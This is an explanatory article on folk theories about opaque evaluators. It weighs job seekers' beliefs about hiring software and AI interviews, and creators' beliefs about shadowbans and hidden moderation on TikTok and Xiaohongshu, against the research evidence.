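# Folk theories of opaque AI evaluators and how they shape user behavior

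## What is a folk theory, and what makes an evaluator opaque?

A folk theory is a non-expert's informal causal account of how a system works, which guides how that person acts towards it. An opaque evaluator is a system that scores, ranks or filters people or their work without showing them the rule it applies. Employers use such systems on job applications, social media platforms on posts, lenders on borrowers and search engines on web pages. The people who depend on the result therefore work out a rule for themselves and act on it.

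Derek Mobley's dispute with Workday, a company that sells hiring software, began with rejections of this kind. Mobley sued in 2023. He claimed that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him, Hale reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026).

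Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday argues instead that its customers made the decisions. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and Workday says that for most of them there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened them. The company adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These are a defendant's arguments, and the court will not hear the motions until March 2027. Still, they point to a real difficulty for applicants like Mobley, who cannot tell from a rejection or from silence whether software judged their applications. Mobley had to supply the cause himself, and his explanation is a folk theory whether or not it turns out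 to be correct.

### Mental models, guesses and superstitions

Researchers do not agree on a single definition of a folk theory. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, counted four definitions in human-computer interaction alone. All four treat a folk theory as informal knowledge, but they differ on whether it has to state a cause. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, thought a strictly causal definition was too narrow and included opinions about a system's likely consequences if they "guide reactions to and behavior towards" it. The causal definition is more useful when the system is an evaluator, because a person who wants to pass needs some idea of what produces a pass.

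The concept closest to a folk theory is the mental model. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes a mental model as an internal picture of a system that lets the user predict how changing an input would change the output. The picture need not match how the system works, just as someone can set a refrigerator's dial without understanding thermodynamics. A folk theory is looser and covers more, including beliefs about why a company built the system. An applicant who thinks the software rejects any form with an empty date field has something close to a mental model. If she thinks instead that companies buy the software so nobody has to answer for a rejection, she has a folk theory that predicts very little about any particular form.

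A guess differs from a folk theory in how firmly a person holds it, and that can change within one conversation. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and judged 60.7% of their theories malleable and 28.6% rigid. One participant stated a theory as fact, then offered it only as guesswork when the interviewer challenged it. Behavior is a better test than confidence. If someone plans posts or applications around a hunch, it functions as a folk theory.

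"Superstition" has no agreed technical sense here, but in everyday use it differs from a folk theory because it needs no explanation of how the evaluator works. Someone who sends every job application at seven in the morning because it worked once, with no idea why it should, has a superstition. If she does it because she believes that the software lists applications by time of arrival and that recruiters start at the top, she has a folk theory, and an employer could tell her whether it is true.

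A false theory can also be useful. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home thermostats, in which some people thought the thermostat worked like a tap, letting through more heat the further they turned it. They were wrong, yet in some cases they used less energy than people who understood the device better. One person interviewed by DeVito and colleagues decided that hashtags were the main driver of distribution on Instagram, began using them, and reported more attention from the intended audience. The researchers called that theory "good enough", whether or not it was technically correct. But DeVito (2021) warns that a theory that has worked once may not work again, because platforms keep changing their criteria and give few signs of it.

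### How the research began

The study of folk theories of algorithms grew out of the finding that many people did not know an algorithm was involved. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) found that 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. Some had blamed their friends when posts did not appear.

In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) asked how users thought Facebook's feed filter worked. They interviewed 40 people before, during and after showing them their filtered feed beside everything their friends had posted. The interviews produced ten folk theories. Some were specific, such as the belief that a friend's posts appear more often the more one interacts with that friend. The beliefs that selection was random, or that Facebook was all-seeing and beyond understanding,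 gave users nothing to act on. When asked to change what their feeds displayed, participants used only two of the ten theories, and eight people could think of no way to do it. "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" one of them said, according to Quartz.

A year later DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz studied folk theories outside the laboratory. They analysed 102,827 tweets posted after a news article wrongly announced that Twitter would replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one. Most of the theories in these tweets were vague and treated the algorithm as an outside force that would spoil the site. In the 2018 interviews about where theories come from, 89% of the 28 participants drew on their own experience of the platform, and half combined this with what friends or the press had told them.

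Researchers have since applied the concept to other systems, including semi-autonomous cars (*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, 2026), where a wrong theory can endanger the driver. But much of what is known about folk theories comes from social media feeds, where a wrong theory usually does little harm. Job applicants have more to lose than social media users and see less of the system.

### The parts of an evaluator

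Few outsiders see how a hiring evaluator works in actual use. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that went through pymetrics from 2018 to 2022. The company screens applicants by having them play online games, and its system has four parts.

The inputs are features of how the applicant plays 12 or 16 short games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. A machine-learning model turns those features into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. To build the model for a given role, pymetrics compares the game play of at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer with random profiles from its database. The system recommends applicants who score above 0.5 but not those who score below it. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below this threshold,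 and human recruiters rarely look at them. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

An employer or vendor can hide any one of these parts and disclose the others:

- **Inputs.** An applicant knows that she is playing games and may have no idea which features of her play count. Pymetrics also stores the features and reuses them for 330 days, so a second application can rest on games from months before.
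- **Score.** The applicant may know exactly what she submitted and never learn what number the model gave it.
- **Threshold.** A score of 0.45 means little to someone who does not know that 0.5 was the pass mark. Employers also displayed the results in different ways, some as two categories, some as a red, yellow and green scale and some as five tiers.
- **Human reviewer.** The applicant may not know whether a recruiter read anything, or whether the recruiter could overrule the software.

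The rule that connects inputs to score is also hidden, and it varies between models. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Anyone who took one rejection as the verdict of "the algorithm" would have been wrong, since the same game play might well have passed the next model. The same data give some support to the opposite suspicion, that one hidden system is behind rejections from many companies. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce, and 42 of the models served more than one company.

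The evaluator is often part of an applicant tracking system (ATS), the software that employers use to collect, store, search and sometimes rank or filter job applications. An employer can have this software but leave the scoring switched off, so applicants may also be unsure whether it scored them at all. According to Workday's filings, each customer decides whether to enable the disputed features and how to configure them.

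### What the person hears back

How much anyone can learn about a hidden rule depends on what comes back from it. There are four main possibilities:

- **Nothing.** Silence may mean a rejection, a cancelled vacancy or a recruiter who has not reached the application yet.
- **A bare outcome.** Under the pymetrics threshold a "no" could follow from a score of 0.49 or of 0.02. If a recruiter had the last word, it could even follow from 0.9. Blind and low-vision job seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) spoke of what they perceived as instant and invisible rejections by AI. They may well have been right, but a bare "no" does not identify who or what sent it.
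- **A score.** With a number, a person can see how far off she was and whether a later change made any difference. She still has to guess what to change.
- **A reason.** This names a factor, such as a missing qualification. It is the most useful form if it is accurate, though an employer may give one factor out of many, or a stock phrase.

Being told the reason for a decision does not give a person the power to contest it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 1,919 US job seekers chose between pairs of hiring systems that varied independently in whether they offered an explanation and whether they allowed an appeal.

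Feedback can also be selective, arriving for some choices or outcomes and not for others. A new employee learns a good deal about why the firm wanted her, while rejected applicants may hear nothing. When feedback is selective, a belief can become self-confirming because acting on it never produces evidence against it.

### Gaming and honest adaptation

Suppose a job advert asks for SQL, a language for querying databases, and software compares each résumé with the advert, as Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature does. One applicant learns SQL and adds it to her résumé. This is honest adaptation, because she has changed the underlying quality in response to the evaluator. Reporting a quality more clearly and truthfully is also honest adaptation, as when an applicant who already knows SQL adds it after forgetting to list it. Another applicant has never written a query but adds SQL anyway.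 He is gaming, which means changing what the evaluator measures without changing the quality that the employer wants it to measure.

Gaming and honest adaptation are hard to tell apart when a person has the skill but describes it in other words. Suppose her résumé says "pulled customer reports from PostgreSQL", and after reading the job advert she changes the line to "wrote SQL queries for customer reports". The edit fits the definition of gaming because it changes the text but not her ability. It also fits the definition of honest adaptation because it reports a true skill more clearly.

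A sensible test is whether the edit makes the evaluator's estimate more accurate. If the software overlooked her skill because it was matching words, the new wording corrects a mistake, and anyone who knows databases would accept either line as a description of the same work. Such rewording is honest adaptation, but it stops being honest when the advert's term claims more than the original, as when someone who only drew up the staff rota says they managed a team.

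Even truthful rewording can make a ranking less accurate. If two applicants are equally good at SQL but only one uses the job advert's wording, the software may rank her first just for that wording.

Gaming does not require lying. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference independent of the candidate's quality. An applicant who has a favored model rewrite her accurate résumé may score higher without adding anything false or telling the employer anything new about her ability. This is gaming by the definition above, though many people would hesitate to call it dishonest.

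Either response can rest on a false folk theory. For example, a person might stuff a résumé with keywords to game a scoring feature that the employer never switched on.

### How researchers study folk theories

Interviews are the most common method for studying how people understand the algorithms of media platforms. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviewed 169 works on the topic. Interviews were the sole method in 42, surveys in 25 and experiments within surveys in 10, and many of the rest combined methods. The reviewers classed 102 as studies of subjective understanding. Only 15 compared people's beliefs with a factual benchmark, mostly on undisputed general points such as whether Facebook personalizes its feed.

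Companies keep their algorithms secret and keep changing them, so outside researchers usually can't check whether a person's beliefs about them are correct. Interviewers who want to hear a person's own theory also have to avoid sounding like examiners. DeVito and colleagues asked participants to arrange cards to show which factors they thought decided who saw their posts, and told them there were no wrong answers. When participants asked whether their ideas were accurate, the interviewers said they did not know. This method brings out detailed beliefs and the reasons behind them, but it can't show which beliefs are true.

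Surveys can show how common a belief is, though a common belief may still be wrong. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people, then used two more samples of about 1,500 each to group the metaphors into underlying theories.

Researchers can test the accuracy of folk theories by building the evaluator themselves. Popowski and colleagues wrote 25 feed-ranking algorithms and assigned each of 1,250 people to one of them. Participants studied a ranked feed, practiced with feedback on each answer, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea, such as recency or the number of likes, and they applied that idea the same way the algorithm did. For all the other algorithms, including ones that ranked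 posts by the share of commas or by likes with random noise added, accuracy was 54%, close to chance. Few job applicants get the practice and immediate feedback that these participants had.

Only 11% of participants gave a description that closely matched their algorithm. Another 8% predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly even though their description matched it weakly or not at all, because the features they were watching tended to rise and fall together. In a feed that ranked posts by likes alone, many people attributed the ranking to retweets, replies or views. Posts with many likes tend to have many retweets, so a theory based on retweets predicts the ranking quite well, but a user who acted on it and tried to collect retweets would gain nothing from them.

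## What do job seekers believe about hiring software, and how much of it is true?

The best-known folk theory about hiring software is that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before a human sees them. Careers advisers teach similar things. *Automatic rejection for your job application?* (2022), a post on the careers blog of UTS, an Australian university, tells students that an automatic rejection email means no human has seen their résumé. Many job seekers also believe that matching the advert's keywords gets an applicant through, that AI interviews score set phrases and smiles, or that employers reject anything that sounds AI-written.

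### Where the 75% figure came from

In *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, Assaf (2020), a recruiter, describes hearing the figure at a presentation and looking for the study behind it. The speaker had cited the résumé-writing company TopResume, which cited a Forbes article that gave no source. Most of the other pages she found gave no source either. Two, from Careerminds and CNBC, credited Preptel, a job search firm that had gone out of business in August 2013, but linked to no study.

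The Interview Guys' *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth* traces the number to a 2012 sales pitch by Preptel for its résumé services, and says the company never published a method. This account is secondhand and comes from a site that sells résumé scoring, so it doesn't establish that the number began with the pitch. Assaf's search found no other explanation of the number's origin.

Journalists kept repeating the figure after the company had closed. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) told a worried reader that it "probably came from a study" by Preptel, then repeated four of Preptel's tips as current advice, a year after the date Assaf gives for the firm's closure. HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants*, from a company that sells such systems, cites a 2019 CNBC headline with the same number. TechRadar's *'75% of resumes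 never reach a human'* instead credits a survey of 1,000 US job seekers by a company called Global Work AI. But job seekers know only whether they heard back, not whether anyone opened the file, so a survey of them can measure how many believe the theory but not how often it is true.

Assaf concluded that the claim is "just false" because no data support it. That goes too far, since the lack of data shows only that nobody has measured the rate. She found one other estimate, in a 2012 Wall Street Journal article, where the management professor John Sullivan said that the systems screen out half of all résumés. She asked him what he based this on and had not heard back when she published.

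### What the software does with an application

The software first parses the résumé, sorting its text into fields such as employer, job title and dates. Fortune warned in 2014 that a program might skip a section headed "Professional Accomplishments" because the heading wasn't "Work Experience", and that it often garbled PDFs. According to the Interview Guys, current systems can handle PDFs and two-column layouts, so much of the formatting advice still in circulation is probably out of date.

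Most application forms also include knockout questions, which are yes-or-no checks on things like work authorization, a license or a degree. The employer decides whether the software immediately rejects applicants who give a wrong answer or passes their applications to a recruiter. Some systems then score how well each remaining résumé matches the advert. Recruiters can sort by that score, search for particular terms, or read applications in the order they arrived. In most cases a person then marks the unsuccessful applicants as rejected.

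*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, distinguishes two kinds of hiring software. An applicant tracking system (ATS) follows applicants through each stage of hiring, while a recruiting management system can score them automatically. Job seekers and most journalists call both an ATS.

Nearly every large employer has an applicant tracking system (ATS). HiringThing reports that 98.5% of Fortune 500 companies and 75% of recruiters and hiring professionals use one, and Voigt's *ATS and Guide to Resumes in 2025* also puts the Fortune 500 figure at over 98%. These figures don't show how often the software rejects applicants, but someone who reads that 98% of big companies "use an ATS" could easily think that 98% let a machine reject people.

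### How often does software reject anyone?

The most direct attempt to find out is *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, for which Enhancv, a company that makes a résumé builder, interviewed 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025. Twenty-three (92%) said that their systems do not automatically reject résumés for formatting, content or design. The other two, who used Bullhorn and BambooHR, had set their systems to reject anyone below a threshold for match or experience. As examples of such rules, Enhancv describes rejecting résumés with a match score under 75% or those that show fewer than seven of ten required technical skills.

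Enhancv's account is useful for showing how some recruiters work, but it is a poor estimate of how common automatic rejection is. Even if the 25 recruiters had been a random sample, two in 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Enhancv's own tallies also conflict. It mentions a third recruiter, on a third system, Phenom, who automatically rejects low scores, and it calls eligibility checks universal in one place but reports in another that 84% of recruiters rely on them. The share of applications rejected automatically may also differ from the share of recruiters who reject automatically, because a few employers with enormous volumes could account for most of these rejections. Recruiters have some reason to describe their own work as attentive, and Enhancv uses the same page to promote templates that it describes as readable by both software and recruiters.

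The 92% also leaves out knockout questions, where software automatically rejects applicants based on their answers, even if recruiters call it something else. One recruiter told Enhancv that a single question about US residence and visa sponsorship removes perhaps 30% of applicants for her technical roles, though that is one person's guess about one kind of job.

In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, one of the 17 people interviewed worried about forms that ask whether the applicant drives. She thought a recruiter who read the whole application might call her anyway, while software would reject everyone who answered no. Her theory is more accurate than the 75% claim, because employers do use software to screen out applicants by their answers to such questions. It also explains why a yes-or-no question can do more harm to a blind applicant than any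 choice of font.

Most employers agree that their hiring process screens out qualified candidates. Fuller and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% of the employers used their software to filter or rank candidates at the first stage. Most used some criterion, such as a gap in full-time employment, to exclude people whatever their other qualifications. And 88% agreed that the process screens out qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because they don't match the exact criteria in the job description, while 94% agreed for middle-skills jobs.

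These numbers don't support the 75% figure, though people who believe it often cite them. The 88% is a share of employers, and an employer would agree with the statement whether it loses one good candidate a year or hundreds. The 90% combines filtering, which can remove an applicant, with ranking, which only moves her down a list. Still, the report is hard to reconcile with the reassuring claim that software only organizes applications.

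Workday reported in court filings that fewer than one in five employers had switched on a disputed AI feature, but Workday is only one vendor and has an interest in a low number. The closest figure to a measured rejection rate is the 41.8% of applications that fell below the pymetrics threshold, but pymetrics scores how applicants play games, not their résumés.

### Rejected, or just never read?

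The 75% claim combines two ideas, that software rejected the résumé and that no human saw it, but the second can be true without the first. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads 250 résumés before she has enough good candidates. No human sees the other 75% of the résumés, even though the software rejected none of them.

Some technology jobs draw 2,000 applicants or more. One of Enhancv's 25 recruiters said he would stop reviewing new résumés at 500 or 1,000, and another might begin interviewing from the first 300 without looking at the rest. About half of the 25 said applying early improves a person's chances because they read résumés in order of arrival, while 36% thought it made little difference.

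Whether the software is to blame for an unread application depends on how the recruiter sorts the pile. If she reads in order of arrival, the unread applicants applied too late, but if she reads in order of match score, the software's ranking determined who went unread. College Recruiter (2026), a job board, argues that a ranking that keeps an application from ever being read amounts to a rejection, and the University of Washington's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) takes the same view. Hiring experts who spoke to Business Insider maintained that people still make most rejections. Both sides can be right about the same vacancy, because the recruiter decides when to stop reading and the ranking determines which applicants she hasn't reached by then.

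The College Recruiter argument is stronger when employers sort by score, because whether software can formally reject a résumé matters little to an applicant ranked 900th. But it doesn't explain every unanswered application. The explanation a job seeker believes affects what she does next. She will change her layout if she blames a parsing error, or apply on the first day if she blames the queue. Applying early takes no extra effort and would help with about half of the recruiters in Enhancv's small sample.

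### Do keywords get an applicant through?

The blind and low-vision job seekers had detailed theories about keywords and methods for applying them. One pasted job descriptions into a word cloud generator, which shows how often each word appears, and worked the most frequent words into a cover letter. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for in a given job, assuming employers' software would look for the same ones. The job seekers learned much of what they knew about AI hiring from friends and other blind job seekers, and one found these contacts more useful than the careers office.

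The word cloud method relies on how often a word appears in a job advert, which is a poor guide to how much the word counts in the selection. For example, "team" may appear eight times and the license the job requires only once. Asking ChatGPT is also an unreliable guide, because the employer may use a different model, a plain keyword search or no software at all.

But keywords do matter in some settings. A recruiter who searches her database for "SQL" will not find a résumé that never uses the word. If a rule requires seven of ten listed skills, naming the seventh can decide whether an applicant passes. TechRadar gives the example of a candidate who writes "increased sales revenue by 30%" when the software is searching for "revenue growth". A program that compares exact words would miss the match, while one that compares meanings might catch it, and the applicant can't tell which kind is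 in use. The Interview Guys reject the 75% figure but claim that most systems forward a résumé that scores 80% or more on keywords, though the same page denies that any "bots" in a modern ATS rate résumés.

Human readers respond to listed skills too. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked which candidate they would invite for interview. CVs that listed AI skills did better by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. Adding a certificate helped only slightly more than declaring the skill alone. The CVs also backed up the declared skills in their job descriptions, so the experiment did not test keywords alone, and choosing between two invented candidates is easier than reading 400 real CVs. Still, the experiment shows that adding a relevant skill can help even when no software is involved.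 An applicant who adds one and gets an interview may therefore be wrong to credit the algorithm.

The best-known evidence against using keywords comes from *Navigating Automated Hiring*. Armstrong and Metaxa (2025) asked 448 computer science students at three Philadelphia universities which strategies they used and whether they had received a job offer. Of these students, 88% had heard of automated résumé readers, but only 38% thought they had any experience with an applicant tracking system. Given how many large employers have one, a good number of the students had probably gone through one without knowing.

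The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each factor related to having at least one offer, holding the other factors fixed.

| Factor | How common among the students | Linked to having an offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding keywords from the job description | 42% | No |
| Testing the résumé with a scanner | 26% | No |
| Practicing for online coding tests | 69% | No |
| Applying to more than 20 companies | 50% | No |
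| Having at least one referral | 57% | No |
| Share of applications made with a referral | Median 3%, mean 12% | Yes |
| Family income | Median $100,000 | Yes |

Armstrong and Metaxa read this as a sign that social advantage matters more than strategies open to everyone, such as keywords and free coding practice. A referral can let an applicant skip the automated stages, and one student described getting a job through a "hiring QR code" from their father.

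This comparison doesn't show that keywords are useless. The students chose their own strategies, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to turn to keywords. That could hide a real benefit, much as people who take cough medicine cough more than people who don't. Many of the students who added nothing may also have had the right words in their résumés already. The survey recorded only whether a student had modified a résumé with keywords, so it would count a student who made one careful edit the same as one who made fifty.

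Job offers also depend on much more than the first screen. Keywords could at best get a student past it, and they can't help with the coding tests and interviews that follow. A study that counted interview invitations might find an effect that a study of offers misses.

The sample was also too small to reliably detect a useful effect. If adding keywords raised a student's chance of an offer from 40% to 48%, a simple comparison would need about 600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The regression on offers had about 128 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of students minus the number of factors in the model), because only 300 of the 448 students were applying for jobs and only 250 gave their family's income. The students also answered in the fall, before some of them would have received their offers.

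The same caution applies to the positive findings. The result for referrals was only just significant (p = 0.041), and in a model with more than a dozen factors, one such result could easily turn up by chance. Students who collect many referrals may also be better connected or more confident in ways that help them anyway. The link with family income has somewhat stronger statistical support (p = 0.013), but it is also a correlation. The survey is fairly strong evidence against a large effect from keywords. If they mattered as much as some résumé services imply, even a sample this small would probably have shown it.

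### Do AI interviews score phrases and smiles?

In many AI interviews, applicants record their answers alone. *Want a job?* (O'Brien, 2021) describes how Dana Anthony interviewed with a computer for a part-time job at Target and was rejected the next day. She didn't know why, and she couldn't tell how the interview had gone because nobody was there to nod or frown.

For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) collected about 18,000 Reddit posts, comments and replies on such interviews from 2023 to early 2025, hand-coded a sample, and interviewed 17 people who had been through one. Nine of the 17 participants and 41 of the Reddit entries described deliberately using certain keywords. Five participants and 18 entries described exaggerated energy, forced smiles or steady eye contact, because the applicants assumed the system tracked these things. One participant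 prepared "like a hackathon", with a calm face and keywords on cue. We can't infer from these counts how common the tactics are among applicants generally, since several of the forums exist for trading interview tips.

The theory about smiles has some basis. Armstrong and Metaxa review research in which computers rated applicants on word choice, fluency, facial expression, posture and eye movements. One of the Reddit users cited a lawsuit that accused the pharmacy chain CVS of using technology from the interview company HireVue to analyze applicants' faces and give them an employability score. But a research prototype and a lawsuit against one employer don't establish what another employer's system measures, and Sakib and colleagues studied applicants' experiences, not how any product scores them.

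Some of the systems may not have scored anything during the interview. Several interviewees had read phrases like "AI-based" in their invitations and expected something like ChatGPT, but found a fixed list of questions and a camera. One was unsure afterwards whether a human had watched the video. That uncertainty makes it hard for an applicant to decide whether to use keywords, which might score well with a program but sound odd to a recruiter.

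Job seekers also transfer fears about one product to another. An autistic Reddit user who had never reached a second interview after a "Workday screening" blamed this on software that judges facial expressions and eye contact. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature works on text and does not use a camera. The user may have attached a fear about video interviews to the company named on the application form.

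Transcription errors may also hurt applicants, though they get less attention than smiling. Three interviewees who were not native English speakers said that the system transcribed their answers badly. If a program scores the transcript, those errors count against them however well they perform on camera. One tried to put on an American accent for such tools, in response to a fault he had seen himself. Applicants who smile for the software are only guessing that it helps, and working on their performance can leave less time to prepare answers. An interviewee with ADHD spent more time preparing how to act than how to answer.

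### Does sounding like an AI get an application rejected?

For years, the standard advice was to write CVs for the hiring software, and chatbots have made that easy. The newest belief conflicts with that advice: Cawley (2026) reports in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* that Gen Z job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI.

Some recruiters do notice when a résumé is written by AI. One recruiter Enhancv interviewed said she recognizes a ChatGPT résumé by its five points, each with a theme in bold. She did not say that she rejects them. She uses ChatGPT herself, and advised checking the text for accuracy and having a person review it. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* turned this into a finding that recruiters viewed AI-generated résumés negatively when it summarized the interviews. Enhancv's own list of things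 that put recruiters off includes heavy graphics, résumés of seven or eight pages and jobs in the wrong order, but not AI-written text.

A language model that evaluates applications may instead favor AI-written ones, as *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* reports. An applicant who removes every trace of AI from her résumé could therefore hurt her chances. But leaving the traces in could also gain her nothing, because the preference is for particular models and she doesn't know which one the employer uses, if any.

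Another autistic Reddit user in the study by Sakib and colleagues had reached a similar theory from experience. The user got no reply to applications written in their own words but got callbacks for those an AI had polished. From a handful of applications to different employers, the user couldn't tell the effect of the polish from luck, and a human might have liked the clearer writing just as much.

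Stephany and colleagues discuss a slower way AI text could hurt applicants. Once anyone can produce a polished application in a minute, employers can no longer learn much about an applicant from polish. Employers who reason this way would give less weight to everyone's prose, including prose written without AI, and look for evidence that is harder to fake. They would not need to detect or punish AI writing to do this.

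The more immediate danger is that the text may be wrong. A blind job seeker who tried LinkedIn's profile-writing tool found that it kept crediting her with expertise in mental health and with programming languages she did not know, including Java. She had wanted to show that she could gather and process data. A recruiter who asked her about Java would have had good reason to turn her down, regardless of how the profile sounded.

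## What do people who post online believe about hidden moderation, and can it be checked?

People who post online get more feedback than most job applicants, because platforms show them how many people have viewed each post. But platforms don't explain why that number changes. When it falls, many people suspect a shadowban, which means the platform has reduced the reach of their posts without telling them. Platforms have done this, and leaked documents have exposed it in a few cases. In at least one other case, people blamed censorship for a problem caused mostly by a power cut.

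### Removed, limited or ignored

A platform can limit a post's reach without removing it by ranking it lower, keeping it out of recommendations or hiding it from search results. According to Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, platforms increasingly do this to "borderline" content instead of removing it. Sometimes the platform tells the user. According to The Deep Dive, a freelance writer found the label "ineligible for recommendation" on two of three TikTok videos, which meant that people could reach those two only through a direct link or the writer's profile. This wasn't a shadowban, because TikTok had disclosed the limit.

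A post can also get few views because few people want to watch it. Most views on TikTok come from its For You feed, which recommends videos to people who don't follow the creator. If the first viewers swipe past a video, a system built to predict interest is unlikely to show it to more people. The algorithm has reduced the video's reach, but only in response to viewers, and it would do the same to any other video they ignored.

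People who post may not be able to tell whether a platform limited their post or the audience ignored it. Removal often brings a notice, but if a platform hides a post from everyone except its author, the author still sees it and notices only that nobody responds. Suppose a creator's videos usually get 2,000 views and the latest gets 200. TikTok may have restricted it, or the first 200 viewers may not have been interested. Ibrahim and Girmay, who studied TikTok from the outside, had the same problem. They say that researchers would need the platform's own logs to distinguish its choices from the audience's behavior.

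In a representative US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, people most often diagnosed their own shadowban by noticing a drop in engagement (44%), followed by looking for their posts from a second account (42%). Using a second account is the better method if the platform has hidden a post completely. Users can't learn much about recommendations this way, because each account gets a different feed and most posts are missing from most feeds anyway.

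### Who do people think the platform suppresses?

The best-known theory of hidden moderation on TikTok is that the algorithm suppresses content connected with marginalized groups. Karizat and colleagues (2021) described this belief in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, based on interviews with 15 TikTok users in the United States. They called it the Identity Strainer Theory because users pictured the algorithm filtering out certain kinds of people. Participants named race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, and political or social justice groups. Fifteen interviews can show what the theory contains but not how many users hold it.

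Other groups have described versions of the strainer theory. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) summarizes a 2021 study by Simpson and Semaan, whose LGBTQ+ participants felt that TikTok unfairly censored their posts and pigeonholed them by showing them content that fitted a conventional idea of queer life. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* extends the theory to Black femme creators, who felt the platform pushed them into stereotyped roles. On this view, a platform can filter a creator who is still visible by promoting only the posts that match what it expects of her.

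Some creators in *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) attributed their lost reach to a "glitch" rather than a deliberate penalty. Their commenters thought creators could wait it out by keeping new videos private until the algorithm stopped suppressing them. Other creators became exhausted and stopped posting.

Too much reach can also be a problem. The transfeminine TikTok creators whom DeVito studied in 2022 saw visibility as a trap, because a widely seen video also reaches hostile viewers. Many users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app known abroad as RedNote, had a related worry when the app launched a World Cup channel in June 2026. They thought the channel was meant to attract men to a platform they regarded as mainly female.

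Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, collected 808 comments from eight busy Xiaohongshu threads about the platform's changing audience and analyzed the 262 that were relevant. Some users attributed the change to the company wanting growth before a stock market listing, while others blamed the recommendation algorithm or the new users. They also disagreed about whether the algorithm could keep different audiences apart. One reported clicking "not interested" at least fifty times and still seeing football, while another said a single click made unwanted posts almost disappear, and both may have been right about their own feeds.

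Seventy comments included both a cause and a response, and the two were closely related (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.583). People who blamed the algorithm mostly turned to technical tools, such as filters or searches meant to retrain the feed. Those who blamed other users more often favored blocking and reporting them, or explaining the community's norms. Part of this relationship is to be expected, since someone who thinks the feed is the problem will naturally use the feed's controls. The comments record what people said they did, or advised others to do, at one moment, so they can't show that changing people's theories would change their behavior.

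Zhou and Zhou cite interview research by Mayworm and colleagues in which marginalized users' theories about moderation informed their decisions to change their vocabulary, post less or leave a platform. If such a theory is false, a user who posts less or leaves because of it loses some or all of their audience without the benefit they expected.

### Which suspicions proved true?

Leaked rules had confirmed part of the identity theory before Karizat and colleagues published it. In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had limited the reach of videos by people with disabilities, and by some queer and fat users, on the grounds that they were likely targets of bullying. TikTok admitted this and said it had dropped the policy. In March 2020 The Intercept published rules requiring moderators to keep videos out of the For You feed if the people in them looked ugly or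 their surroundings looked poor. TikTok said it had already stopped using those rules.

These documents cover several of the groups that the 15 interviewees named, including disabled, fat, poor and LGBTQ people. They don't confirm the belief about race, and they don't show what TikTok was doing in 2021 or does now. Still, a disabled creator who suspected TikTok of hidden moderation in 2019 was right, even if she had no good evidence.

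TikTok has also confirmed that its staff can do the opposite and boost chosen videos, according to a Forbes report relayed in *TikTok Employees Arbitrarily Decide What Goes Viral* (Johnson, 2023), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters. Boosting a video doesn't penalize any particular creator, but it leaves a little less of viewers' limited time for everyone else. A creator who saw a worse video take off for no visible reason may have been right that its success wasn't automatic.

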